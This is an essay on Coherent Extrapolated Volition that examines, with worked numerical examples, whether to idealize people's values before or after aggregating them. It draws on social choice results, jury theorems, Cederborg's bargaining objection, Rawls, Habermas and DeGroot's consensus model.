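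The same thing happens with Fred and Steve. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Fred then gives the evidence a probability of 0.74, and Steve gives it 0.26. Averaging first and then updating gives 0.80, the same as updating each man's probability and then averaging with those two numbers as weights (0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.31). In effect, pooling first gives Fred more weight because he predicted the evidence better. If both men had thought the evidence equally probable, their weights would not change and averaging would commute with updating. Yang proves that, given his two unanimity conditions, averaging with fixed weights is the only rule that commutes in all such cases.

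Whether the reward is appropriate depends on the group's purpose. Yang concedes that penalizing Alice may be unfair if the decision is made on behalf of Alice and Bob themselves. CEV is such a case. It makes sense for the AI to trust Alice less about outbreaks, but her poor forecast is hardly a reason to give less weight to what she wants.

### The duel

The examples so far combine either values or beliefs. A person's preference between two actions usually depends on both, and in that case even complete agreement can mislead. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back out. Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and gives himself a 0.9 chance of winning. (In the original, losing is worth −5 and each man is at least 85% sure of victory.)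 The duel is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to each of them, so both want to fight. If they agreed that the odds were even, it would be worth −0.5 to each, and neither would want to fight.

If the two men agreed on the odds, they could not both want to fight, because each needs more than a two-thirds chance of winning for the duel to be worth it, and their chances add up to 1. So if the AI tells each man the true odds before asking what he wants, at most one will still choose the duel. If it asks first, both say yes. As with the vote for box A, later idealization can't correct the men's beliefs about the odds, because the ballots don't include them.

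An AI that pools beliefs and values separately would reach a different composite. Averaging the men's beliefs gives each an even chance of winning, and averaging their values puts either man's victory at −0.5, so the composite refuses the duel. Two ways of pooling before idealization therefore disagree, which means the choice includes how to pool as well as whether to pool before or after idealization.

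Averaging the men's preferences would give the same answer as averaging the beliefs and values behind them if the men had the same beliefs or the same values. If both men wanted Fred to win, for example, and disagreed only about his chances, either method would give the duel a value of −0.5. The methods give different answers when the men's beliefs and values both differ, with each man most confident of the outcome he likes best.

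Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, show that the conflict is general. They require the group's beliefs to depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values. The group must also adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs can meet all these requirements. Even a dictator for beliefs isn't enough in the duel, because if the group adopts Fred's 0.9 but averages the two men's values, the duel is still worth −0.5. Fred's values would also need more than about 70% of the weight for the group to favor the duel, as both men do.

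Most responses give up the Pareto principle, the rule that unanimous preferences always bind the group. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that unanimity is "spurious", and has no authority by itself, when people agree for incompatible reasons. The argument applies even to ideally reflective people, who can defend their preferences but may still disagree about probabilities. Idealization therefore removes spurious unanimity only if it also makes people's reasons compatible, and an AI that looks for agreement among idealized wishes should record the reasons behind them.

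Gilboa and his coauthors keep a weaker version of the Pareto principle, which applies only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's values must then be a linear combination of individual values, and likewise for its beliefs. The weaker principle no longer requires the group to endorse the duel, but it brings back the problem with new evidence, because averaging beliefs linearly and then updating can give a different result from updating first. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, looks for rules that keep a group rational both at each moment and as it learns. Given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, the only such rules combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

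Agreement about probabilities can also be spurious. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the weaker principle can contradict what everybody would prefer if they shared their private information. Suppose a diamond is in box A, B or C. Fred has looked in A and found it empty, and Steve has looked in B and found it empty. Each thinks there is an even chance that the diamond is in C, so each would refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is. They agree on the probability and on refusing the ticket, but their combined information shows that the diamond is in C. Averaging their probabilities still gives C a probability of one half. Geometric pooling gives the right answer because it rules out any box that either man has ruled out, but it would also rule out A if Fred had only imagined looking there.

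### When the orders agree

Some conditions for agreement are of little practical help. If everyone starts with the same values and A respects unanimity, there is only one set to idealize, so the order can't matter. It also can't matter if A always adopts Fred's values. And if E gave everyone the same values regardless of what they started with, both orders would produce those values. Agreement between the two orders is therefore no evidence that either step is a good one, since they would also agree if E brainwashed everyone identically.

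A more useful condition is that the two steps rest on the same idea of distance. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, studies people whose probabilities don't add up. Amira gives a flu pandemic in a certain year a probability of 0.5 and gives no pandemic 0.1. Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Correcting such beliefs is a small piece of idealization, much like removing what Yudkowsky calls muddle. One method adds the same amount to both of a person's numbers until they sum to 1, which takes Amira to 0.7 and 0.3. Another multiplies both by the same factor, which takes her to about 0.83 and 0.17. With equal weights for the two experts, the group's probability of a pandemic is:

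| | Correct by adding | Correct by multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 in both orders | 0.54 correcting first, 0.50 averaging first |
| Geometric pooling | 0.50 correcting first, 0.56 pooling first | 0.56 in both orders |

Each pooling rule commutes with one method of correction and not with the other. Pettigrew explains this by treating both steps as searches for the nearest acceptable point. Correcting Amira's probabilities means finding the consistent probabilities closest to hers. Combining her probabilities with Benito's means finding the probabilities with the smallest average distance from theirs. For a large family of distance measures, the steps commute if both use the same measure in the same direction, from the new probabilities to the old. Finding the consistent probabilities closest on average to everyone's, in a single step, also gives the same answer.

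A designer could therefore choose E and A as a matched pair. This would work for the part of idealization that removes contradictions while changing people as little as possible. It wouldn't obviously work for the rest, because someone who learns a great deal or matures for fifty years may end up far from where they started, and idealization is meant to allow that. Pettigrew claims only that his results show which method of correction goes with averaging and which goes with geometric pooling, not that either way of pooling is right.

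The two orders can also give different answers because A receives different information in each. In Yang's example, after a medical test, Alice gives a patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy and Bob gives 0.8. If the test had gone the other way, their figures would have been 0.5 and 0, so both regard the actual result as good news. The final figures alone don't show this, because they would be the same if both experts had taken the result as bad news, or if Alice ignored tests altogether. Under separate idealization, an A that receives only idealized values similarly has no information about how people reached them. A designer could also give A the starting views, but A would then be a different rule from the one in the formulas.

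### From beliefs to values

These results apply almost directly when idealization only corrects people's beliefs about the world, such as Fred's mistake about the diamond. Bayes' rule describes the correction, and people can at least try to agree on how strong the evidence is. But idealization may also change what people care about, as when Fred lets go of his hatred of Steve. There is no accepted equation for that kind of change, so nobody can check whether it is linear or whether an argument moves everyone's values by the same factor. A good argument against revenge may hardly affect one person and transform another. It seems safer to expect the two orders to give different answers until someone shows that they don't.

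Values also lack a common scale, whereas a probability of 0.4 means the same thing for Fred as for Steve. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2017), Pettigrew explains that the standard theory of rational choice fixes a person's utilities, the numbers that represent how much they value outcomes, only up to a change of scale. Values of 8, 10, 1 and 2 describe the same person as 17, 21, 3 and 5, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. The average of two people's utilities therefore depends on a choice of units that their preferences don't determine. The animal example avoided this problem by assuming that a weight of 0.4 means the same for all three people. If a designer instead rescales everyone's values to run from 0 to 1, the rescaling depends on each person's best and worst outcomes. Reflection may change those, so the two orders can give different results even if reflection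 itself is linear.

Economists often treat disagreements in values, unlike disagreements in beliefs, as harmless. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept trade based on different tastes, "because tastes cannot be wrong", but are suspicious of trade based on incompatible beliefs, since at least one side may be mistaken. If Fred likes apples and Steve likes pears, their agreement to swap fruit isn't spurious. CEV can't fully adopt this view, because it assumes that people would want to change some of their present values. If Fred's wish to fight comes from a hatred he would disown, agreement based on it looks suspect even when both men know the odds. Mongin likewise argues that spurious unanimity can occur even without uncertainty.

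The discursive dilemma applies here with the least adjustment. It requires only that people judge several connected questions and draw conclusions from their answers, with no need for a common scale, evidence or a theory of how values change. Moral views have this structure, and more thought may make the problem more frequent, because people who think longer connect more of their judgments.

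## Idealizing each person alone and combining the results

Separate idealization leaves every conflict between people until the last step, when the aggregation rule has to resolve whatever they still disagree about, which may be a lot.

### The procedure

The AI starts with a list of people, which Arbital proposes should be everyone alive. This leaves out animals and the dead, but the living can include them later if their own idealized values favor it. A commenter on Arbital replied that people will argue about any list and how to weight the people on it. For example, a rich person may want to weight people by their present influence, and a parent of many children may want to count future generations.

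The AI then models each person, and a model detailed enough to be accurate might be conscious. If so, simulating Fred's fifty years of solitary reflection would amount to keeping someone in solitary confinement for fifty years, and the AI would do this to billions of simulated people. Banning conscious models would prevent this, but Yudkowsky worries that a ban could bias the results, for instance by keeping the AI from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

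Next, the designer fixes what Fred may learn about others. He can learn a great deal about other people as they are now without breaking the separation. Yudkowsky once discussed a father who intends to have his daughter's genitals cut. He suggested giving the father full knowledge of the different lives she might lead, as though he had lived them himself. He also suggested having a petty thief read everything in the Library of Congress, including everything about morality. The library is a borderline case because its books contain other people's reflection, although their authors finished it before the thief began.

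The idealization then runs once for each person. If Fred's could produce several results, the AI must merge them or carry the whole range forward. People who start with similar values may end up with very different ones. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot on slightly different headings are still close after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. In the essay's simplest model, each person's view wanders at random, independently of everyone else's. The average distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model includes nothing that would draw views together, such as an argument everyone finds convincing. It describes what happens if reflection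 is mostly random drift, and nobody has shown that it is.

Before the AI can add up the results, it has to put them on a common scale, for instance from 0 for each person's worst option to 1 for the best. Suppose a town can build a park or a library. Fred wants the park and Steve wants the library, so the two options tie at 1 each. Then somebody adds a prison to the list. Fred rates it the same as the library, but for Steve the drop from park to prison is 24 times as large as the drop from library to park. Steve's scores are now 1 for the library, 0.96 for the park and 0 for the prison, so the park beats the library by 1.96 to 1. The park wins because Steve dislikes the prison so much that adding it shrinks the gap between his scores for the library and the park from 1 to 0.04, even though neither man wanted the prison.

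*No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in the Forethought series, reports a similar effect when combining moral theories. A cautious option has a 90% chance of a pleasant, conventional utopia, with small chances of extinction and of something much better. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of the much better future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If every theory's scale runs from extinction to the best feasible future, the cautious option wins easily, and the ambitious one ranks far below extinction. Equalizing the variance of each theory's values makes the two options nearly equal. A third method, which the essay calls pairwise, makes the ambitious option far more attractive.

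Even with a common scale, the result depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose Fred, Steve and their neighbor Ana have finished reflecting and must decide what to do with a valley. Each of them gets a score of 0 if they fail to agree.

| | Farm | Reserve | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Steve | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Ana | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Product | 0 | 270 | 343 |

A majority vote chooses the farm, which two of the three like best. An equally weighted sum chooses the reserve. Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation, chooses the lake because it has the largest product of the three people's gains over no agreement. The bargaining result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the valley would then become a farm, any other choice would leave Fred and Steve worse off, so bargaining would choose the farm.

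### Why keep people apart?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave an early argument for separation in *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguishes the will of all, the sum of people's private wishes, from the general will, which considers only the common interest. He thinks that if well-informed citizens deliberated but "had no communication one with another", their many small differences would add up to the general will, and the decision would always be good. Factions undermine this because "there are no longer as many votes as there are men", only as many as there are factions. If a state must have factions, he wants as many as possible, of equal size.

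This is close to allowing information while excluding influence. But Rousseau's citizens had grown up in one society, and he only asked them to make up their minds alone, which is much less isolation than modeling Fred alone for fifty years.

The Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785 shows how much independence can improve a group's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the votes are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with only 60% if all 101 are copies of one voter.

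Voters in Rousseau's factions are only partly independent. Suppose the 101 voters belong to five parties of nearly equal size, each voting as its leader does, and each leader is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 68% of the time. If one party has 51 members, its leader decides every vote, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. But independence makes the majority less reliable when people tend to be wrong. If each of the 101 voters is independently right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

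People who never meet can still be misled by the same thing, so keeping them apart doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If you know the defendant is innocent and ten jurors have voted to convict, you should expect the eleventh to do so too, even if none of them have spoken to each other. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its reliability approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time. One juror is then right 58% of the time and a majority of 101 about 88% of the time, but no jury, however large, can do better than 90%.

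This limit matters for CEV because the AI would give everyone the same facts and arguments and idealize everyone by the same procedure. If that procedure is biased, for example toward whatever is easy to put into words, it will push eight billion people in the same direction, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. A designer could reduce this risk by using several different procedures, but then Fred's result would partly depend on which one he happened to get.

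### Do values have right answers?

Condorcet's voters answer questions such as whether a defendant is guilty. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem could also cover values and preferences if having them can be correct or incorrect, a claim that is more controversial for values and preferences than for beliefs.

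Preferences about pizza toppings can't be right or wrong. If 60% of idealized people want mushrooms, polling more of them gives a better estimate of how many want mushrooms, but it doesn't make mushrooms more likely to be the correct choice. Independence can't make the majority more likely to be right here either, but it still has some value because each vote reflects the voter's own wishes rather than a party leader's.

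It is less clear whether Condorcet's reasoning applies to moral questions. On the theory of ethics behind CEV, as Arbital describes it, what is right in Fred's sense of the word is what an idealized Fred would want. Steve's considered judgment is then evidence about what is right in that sense only to the extent that the two men are alike. Condorcet's reasoning applies better if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's mind, although it still requires people to be right more often than wrong.

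The AI has to decide whether to ask idealized people what is right or what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may learn a moral truth without being moved by it, or may avoid learning it because it would move them. Suppose 101 idealized people correctly judge, by a large majority, that they ought to give away most of their money, but most of them still don't want to. A vote on what is right and a vote on what people want would then give opposite answers, and Condorcet's theorem could apply only to the vote on what is right.

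### What one person could reach alone

Yudkowsky has said he would want an AI to extrapolate people across at least the kind of gap that separates Archimedes from the modern world. He found it an interesting question whether Archimedes, alone in a spacesuit and thinking, would ever cross that gap, but he left it open.

The result depends heavily on what information and company Archimedes has. With only his own memories, he might spend a thousand years refining Greek morality. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had programmed their values directly into a superintelligence, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. The AI could describe a slave's life to him in as much detail as he could bear. But no slave would argue with him, and he might see little reason to dwell on what he had learned. As Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, societies moved away from cruelty and discrimination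 partly because the victims persuaded others, protested and went on strike.

Idealizing people together would help less with some of the remaining questions. The same essay notes that chickens can't organize, that people who don't exist can't complain about not existing, and that someone could design digital minds never to object to servitude. None of these victims would argue their own case in a shared history either, though other people could still speak for them, as opponents of factory farming do now.

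Infants raise a different problem, because a six-month-old cannot make use of facts. Yudkowsky worries that a baby idealized alone might never arrive at a human life, and the same worry applies to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. For someone with Alzheimer's, the AI could perhaps start from the values the person had before the illness, but a baby has no earlier values.

As a remedy, he considers making every mind grow to some minimum level first, so that a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing how to develop further. But a child can't grow up without a language and people to speak it with. If the AI gives a baby modeled parents in Belfast, it has probably also decided whether the baby will be Catholic or Protestant. A designer could leave babies out and rely on the adults' values to represent them. The Arbital article favors including them,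 partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. The procedure would then have to exempt babies from its ban on influence, even though influence changes them more than anyone else.

The AI may also need information about other people to understand Fred. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, has granted that an AI may be unable to extrapolate a person reasonably if it has no information about any other human. He doesn't think this makes one person's values the same kind of thing as a group's. You might be unable to understand one of Fred's cells without studying the others, yet Fred could still want something that would kill all of them, such as moving his mind to a computer. Cederborg's concession is also compatible with idealizing each person separately, because an AI can study millions of people to learn how minds like Fred's develop without letting any of them talk to the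 modeled Fred.

### Minorities and hatreds

Idealizing each person alone protects people who would give way under pressure from others. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century. The US government pressed it to stop, the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to show how outward conformity can turn into sincere belief. An AI that idealized a Mormon of 1880 alone might find a belief in polygamy that he would have lost if idealized together with others. But they also cite British pressure as a reason why many countries abolished slavery, and a slaveholder idealized alone would escape that pressure too.

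A minority view that survives reflection can still be lost when the results are combined. Under majority rule, a majority can ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. A sum weighted by how much each person cares can protect the minority when its members care much more. Suppose 95 people would each gain 0.01 from a practice that hurts animals, and five people would each lose 0.5. The total loss of 2.5 exceeds the total gain of 0.95, so the practice is rejected. Arbital gives roughly this reason for expecting animals to be safe, since few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence can supply everything else.

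Arbital also considers a worse case, in which 90% of idealized people want to own artificial people as slaves and would enjoy it enough to outweigh everyone else. It tentatively proposes extrapolating the people who contributed to building the AI as a separate group, and letting that group accept or reject the result for all humanity. This veto gives the contributors a lot of power, but they can't edit the result to favor themselves. If the group rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes if it had unchecked power. If the group rejects that result too, the AI shuts down.

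Yudkowsky's argument about cancelling hatreds is more hopeful. Suppose 100 Catholics and 100 Protestants in Belfast each want good things for their own side and equally bad things for the other. If each wish counts as +1 or −1, the Catholics' welfare gets +100 from Catholics and −100 from Protestants, for a total of zero, and the Protestants' welfare also totals zero. Adding one person like Gandhi, who wishes everybody well, raises each total to +1, so a single benevolent person decides the outcome. Yudkowsky compares such benevolent wishes to the photons in a laser. The argument doesn't require anyone to have met, so if it works, it is a good reason to think separate reflection could be enough.

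However, it works only when the hatreds balance. With 180 Catholics and 20 Protestants, the Protestants' welfare gets +20 and −180, and even a hundred Gandhis couldn't make up the difference. Hatreds also add up when many groups hate the same people, as many once hated witches. If the haters are like Fred and wish they were rid of their hatred, idealization should weaken it before the results are combined. Yudkowsky's rule that coherence should be easier to counter than to create would also help the 20 Protestants, because they would object strongly, but that is one of the rules he later made optional.

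### Cederborg's bargaining problem

Adding up people's values at least weighs one person's hatred against other people's goodwill, but in bargaining, hatred can be an advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament of delegates, one group for each theory, who negotiate and vote. Arbital later applied the idea to CEV, with delegates representing idealized people instead of theories. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome, although no lottery takes place. This gives small groups some influence, whereas otherwise any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. But it also means that the delegates treat rule by a randomly chosen dictator as the fallback if they can't agree.

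*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg 2023) shows that this fallback gives enormous power to people with terrible wishes. Yudkowsky restates the problem in a note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, hell is worth −100. If the talks fail, everyone else faces a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, which is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore agree to a future that contains nothing for them, and the 1% could take everything.

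If such people make up a fraction f of the population, the fallback is worse than nothing once hell is more than (1 − f)/f times as bad as heaven is good. That threshold is 4 times for one sadist in a group of five, 99 times for 1% of people, and about a million times for one person in a million, though a superintelligence could probably devise a hell even that bad.

In Cederborg's original version, the outcome is worse than nothing. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the greatest possible punishment. They would trade a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates would accept the same trade, because they too must bargain as if the fanatics might win a lottery. So nearly the whole parliament votes for the lesser punishment, which can be arbitrarily horrible, provided that the greatest one is far worse.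 A policy of ignoring threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics aren't bluffing. Better idealization wouldn't help either, because Cederborg already assumes that every delegate perfectly represents an idealized person.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023. He agreed that bargaining shouldn't start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

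What to do instead is less clear. If the fallback is that nothing happens, the fanatics can no longer count on a chance of hell. But if everyone must agree, a fanatic who would rather have nothing than see heretics happy can veto heaven. Adding up values isn't obviously safe either, because hell can do to everyone what the prison did to Steve. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic, hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and the lesser punishment is exactly as bad as heaven is good. If each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, replacing heaven with the punishment lowers each ordinary person's score by only about 0.002, or about 0.2 in total. The punishment then wins if the fanatic rates it a little more than a fifth of the way from heaven to hell.

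Cederborg proposes filtering people's wishes before combining them. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so it is excluded from the parliament. He thinks this solves the problem on any ordinary reading of the terms. But someone has to decide which preferences are "about" Steve. A wish that Steve pay more tax or stop polluting the river seems to be about him. An inquisitor may also sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, and the AI would need its own account of well-being to answer him.

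Yudkowsky refuses to put even a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he would leave the matter to humanity's idealized wishes. Cederborg thinks this is a mistake, because billions of other people will then decide which preferences about Steve count.

Earlier contact might help a little. A fanatic who grows up among heretics may come to like them, whereas one who reflects alone may only make his theology more consistent. But contact would have to win over nearly every fanatic, since reducing their share from 1% to 0.1% only raises the threshold from 99 to 999. Contact could also spread the fanaticism. A designer therefore can't rely on contact to make up for a bad fallback.

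### Trade after separate reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the same values, even with superintelligent advisers. They think the most likely route to a very good future is that some people converge on the right view and then trade with the rest. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in their essay raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

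Trade works best when people care about different things. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way while the small group takes all the other galaxies it can reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise.

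People who have grown more alike don't necessarily have more to trade. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship will serve both gods. The hardest case is two groups that each want to use all resources in a very particular way. Neither can offer the other much more than it would get by keeping its own share.

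Threats could undo the gains. Someone who cares nothing for animals can threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does care. If people end up using 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and this does 100 times as much harm as the same resources could do good, the future is worth less than nothing, by the same arithmetic as in Cederborg's problem. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, people who make such threats would be acting strategically, so a ban on threats might stop them. According to the essay, such a ban might not hold, because threats are hard to define even in today's laws.

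People may also find it easier to agree now than later. Many people today could get most of what they want from a modest amount of wealth. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about things they always want more of, which would make a bargain harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people might also accept a widely endorsed way of reflecting more readily before they know what it would lead them to value. Arbital makes a similar point with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence, and they would agree to this most easily before it had produced an answer. Separate idealization can take advantage of this only if people choose the rule for combining the results before the AI tells anyone what they would come to want.

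## Letting people reflect together

When people reflect together, the designer has to organize their conversation as well as improve each individual, and the way the designer organizes it helps determine which values the AI serves.

### Organizing the conversation

The designer has to answer at least six questions:

- Who meets whom? If Fred spent one minute with each of eight billion people, he would need about 15,000 years. The AI could simulate all of that, or have him meet a random sample, his neighbors, or people who disagree with him.
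- In what order do they meet, and does Fred think alone before he talks or afterwards?
- How long do they talk? A fixed period may cut some arguments off halfway, while waiting for agreement favors whoever can hold out longest.
- How persuasive may they be? Someone who thinks faster and knows more is also better at changing other people's minds. The AI could give everyone the same eloquence, or rewrite every argument in the same plain style.
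- Which influences does the AI filter out? Lies and threats are obvious candidates. Flattery, tears and jokes are harder to judge.
- How does the AI settle whatever disagreement remains? People who know the rule will talk with it in mind. If a majority decides, nobody needs to convince the last 49%, and if everyone must agree, a holdout can demand concessions.

Baum also asks what to do with contradictions that survive within a person's values. Yudkowsky expects social interaction to be too complicated to predict exactly, though no more so than one person's volition. The AI could run many conversations with different guest lists and treat the variation in their results as spread. It would still need to know which conversations to try and how much weight to give each. Random guest lists may not be neutral, because in groups of ten, someone whose view only 1% of people share has about a 91%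 chance of meeting nobody else who holds it.

### Why people might need one another

Many of the arguments that change someone's mind come from other people. The AI can't just give Fred a complete list of these arguments, because nobody can write that list in advance. Steve may think of his best objection only after hearing Fred defend a proposal, and Fred's reply may lead them to a proposal neither had considered.

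The philosopher John Rawls called his method for justifying moral views reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, you start from judgments made in circumstances suited to moral thought and look for general principles that account for them. Where judgments and principles conflict, you revise one or the other until they fit. In the more demanding version, you also consider every plausible rival set of principles and the arguments for it.

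In principle, one person could do all of this alone. Rawls doubted that anyone could in practice, and Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, infers that justification has to be a social activity. But Rawls thinks we can also direct a justification at ourselves when we are undecided, and not only at people who hold a different view, so his description also covers reasoning alone. An AI could also give Fred enough time and intelligence to study every rival theory, which makes an argument from human limits much weaker here.

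Rawls's later work suggests a reason for people to talk that more computing power wouldn't remove. In *Political Liberalism*, he asks which principles of justice citizens with different religions and philosophies could share. He describes the discussion as "a dialogue; indeed, an omnilogue", meaning a conversation that includes everyone. He calls the equilibrium general when all citizens accept the same conception of justice. Besch, in *Patterns of Justification*, reads Rawls as giving actual reasonable citizens a full say in this. On that reading, the principles behind people's shared institutions need those people's agreement, which even a brilliant solitary thinker can't give for them. This is also a difficulty for CEV, because a simulated Steve's agreement is not the actual Steve's. Requiring citizens to be "reasonable" also excludes some people, such as those who reject fair cooperation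 altogether.

#### Habermas and the limits of imagination

Immanuel Kant asked whether you could will that everyone act on your rule, a test you can apply alone. In *Communicative Ethics*, Jürgen Habermas (1998) objects that Kant assumed each of us can imagine being in everyone else's situation. That may work among people who live similar lives and want similar things, but in a mixed society, each person also has to test a rule from their own understanding of themselves and the world. Suppose Fred proposes that doctors always tell patients when they are dying. He imagines himself in Steve's hospital bed and finds that he would want to know, but he is still judging by his own values. Steve might object that in his family, the children bear such news so that their father doesn't have to.

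Habermas replaces Kant's test with a discourse principle, by which a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a practical discussion. Anyone with something relevant to say must be allowed to take part and have an equal chance to speak. Participants must mean what they say and speak without coercion, so that only "the unforced force of the better argument" decides. Habermas also wants people to agree because the reasons convince them, not because they have struck a bargain. An AI would therefore have to tell whether Steve agrees because he is convinced or because he gets something in return.

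Some critics doubt that discussion achieves more than one well-informed person could by imagining other people's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* points out that no actual discussion could include everyone a rule affects, since some of them are not yet born. Habermas therefore lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. But if two people may do this for everyone else, it is hard to see why one person may not do it alone.

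An AI makes this objection stronger, because it could give Fred a far more accurate description of Steve than Fred would get by talking to him. But a description of Steve as he is today leaves out how he would change after hearing Fred's reply. If the AI tells Fred that too, the two men are reflecting together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection by the philosopher McMahon, who finds two ideas of dialogue in Habermas. In the weaker one, each person judges independently whether a rule would satisfy everyone's interests, and the rule is valid if they all agree that it would. This is close to idealizing people separately and then requiring unanimity. In the stronger one, the group forms a joint judgment, and each person waits for all the others before deciding. McMahon considers the stronger version incoherent, partly because it leaves nobody with a reason to judge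 from their own perspective. An AI could perhaps keep people from waiting for one another by having everyone start with a provisional view and revise it in rounds.

#### Values about a shared life

Some values concern a shared life, and one person can't fully work them out alone. Suppose Fred and Ana are close friends who want above all to live near each other. If their values were idealized separately, Fred might choose the coast and Ana the mountains, and they would end up far apart although neither had made a mistake. Fred could instead wish to live wherever Ana does, but if Ana also wishes to live wherever Fred does, their wishes are compatible but don't determine a place. They could choose a place by flipping a coin, but that would be a poor way to choose a religion, a language or a way of bringing up children, which people usually develop together.

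Habermas thinks that people in a mixed society who try to settle on one way of life through discussion will discover that they have competing ideas of the good. He hopes they can still agree on rules for living together. Even after a perfect discussion, then, their different ideas of the good would still need to be aggregated.

### Adding conversation to the three views about animals

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how the members of a committee might reach a common opinion. In each round, everyone replaces their view with a weighted average of the current views, including their own. The weights represent how much each person heeds each of the others, and they stay fixed. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, notes that the opinions could be tastes rather than beliefs in the strict sense, so one can apply the model to values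 too.

Take the three people who give animals' interests weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and suppose they heed one another as follows:

| | First person's view | Second person's view | Third person's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third person | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

After one round, the first person has moved from 0.9 to 0.8 and the other two from 0.4 to 0.6. After two rounds, the first person is at 0.76 and the other two are at 0.68. Each round shrinks the gap between them to two fifths of its previous size, and all three approach 0.73.

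The figure of 0.73 comes from each person's influence weight, the share of the group's final view that traces back to that person's starting view. The group reaches the same final view whether we start from the original views or from the views after one round. In that round, the first person keeps 0.8 of their own view and the other two each take in 0.4 of it. If the first person's weight is w, then w = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w), which gives w = 2/3. The other two have weights of 1/6 each, so the final view is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.4, or about 0.73.

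Under the earlier rule for solitary reflection, each view moves halfway to the nearer extreme. If the three people talk first, they agree on 0.73, and reflection then moves them to 0.87. If they reflect first, they start talking at 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2, and with the same influence weights they agree on 0.70.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
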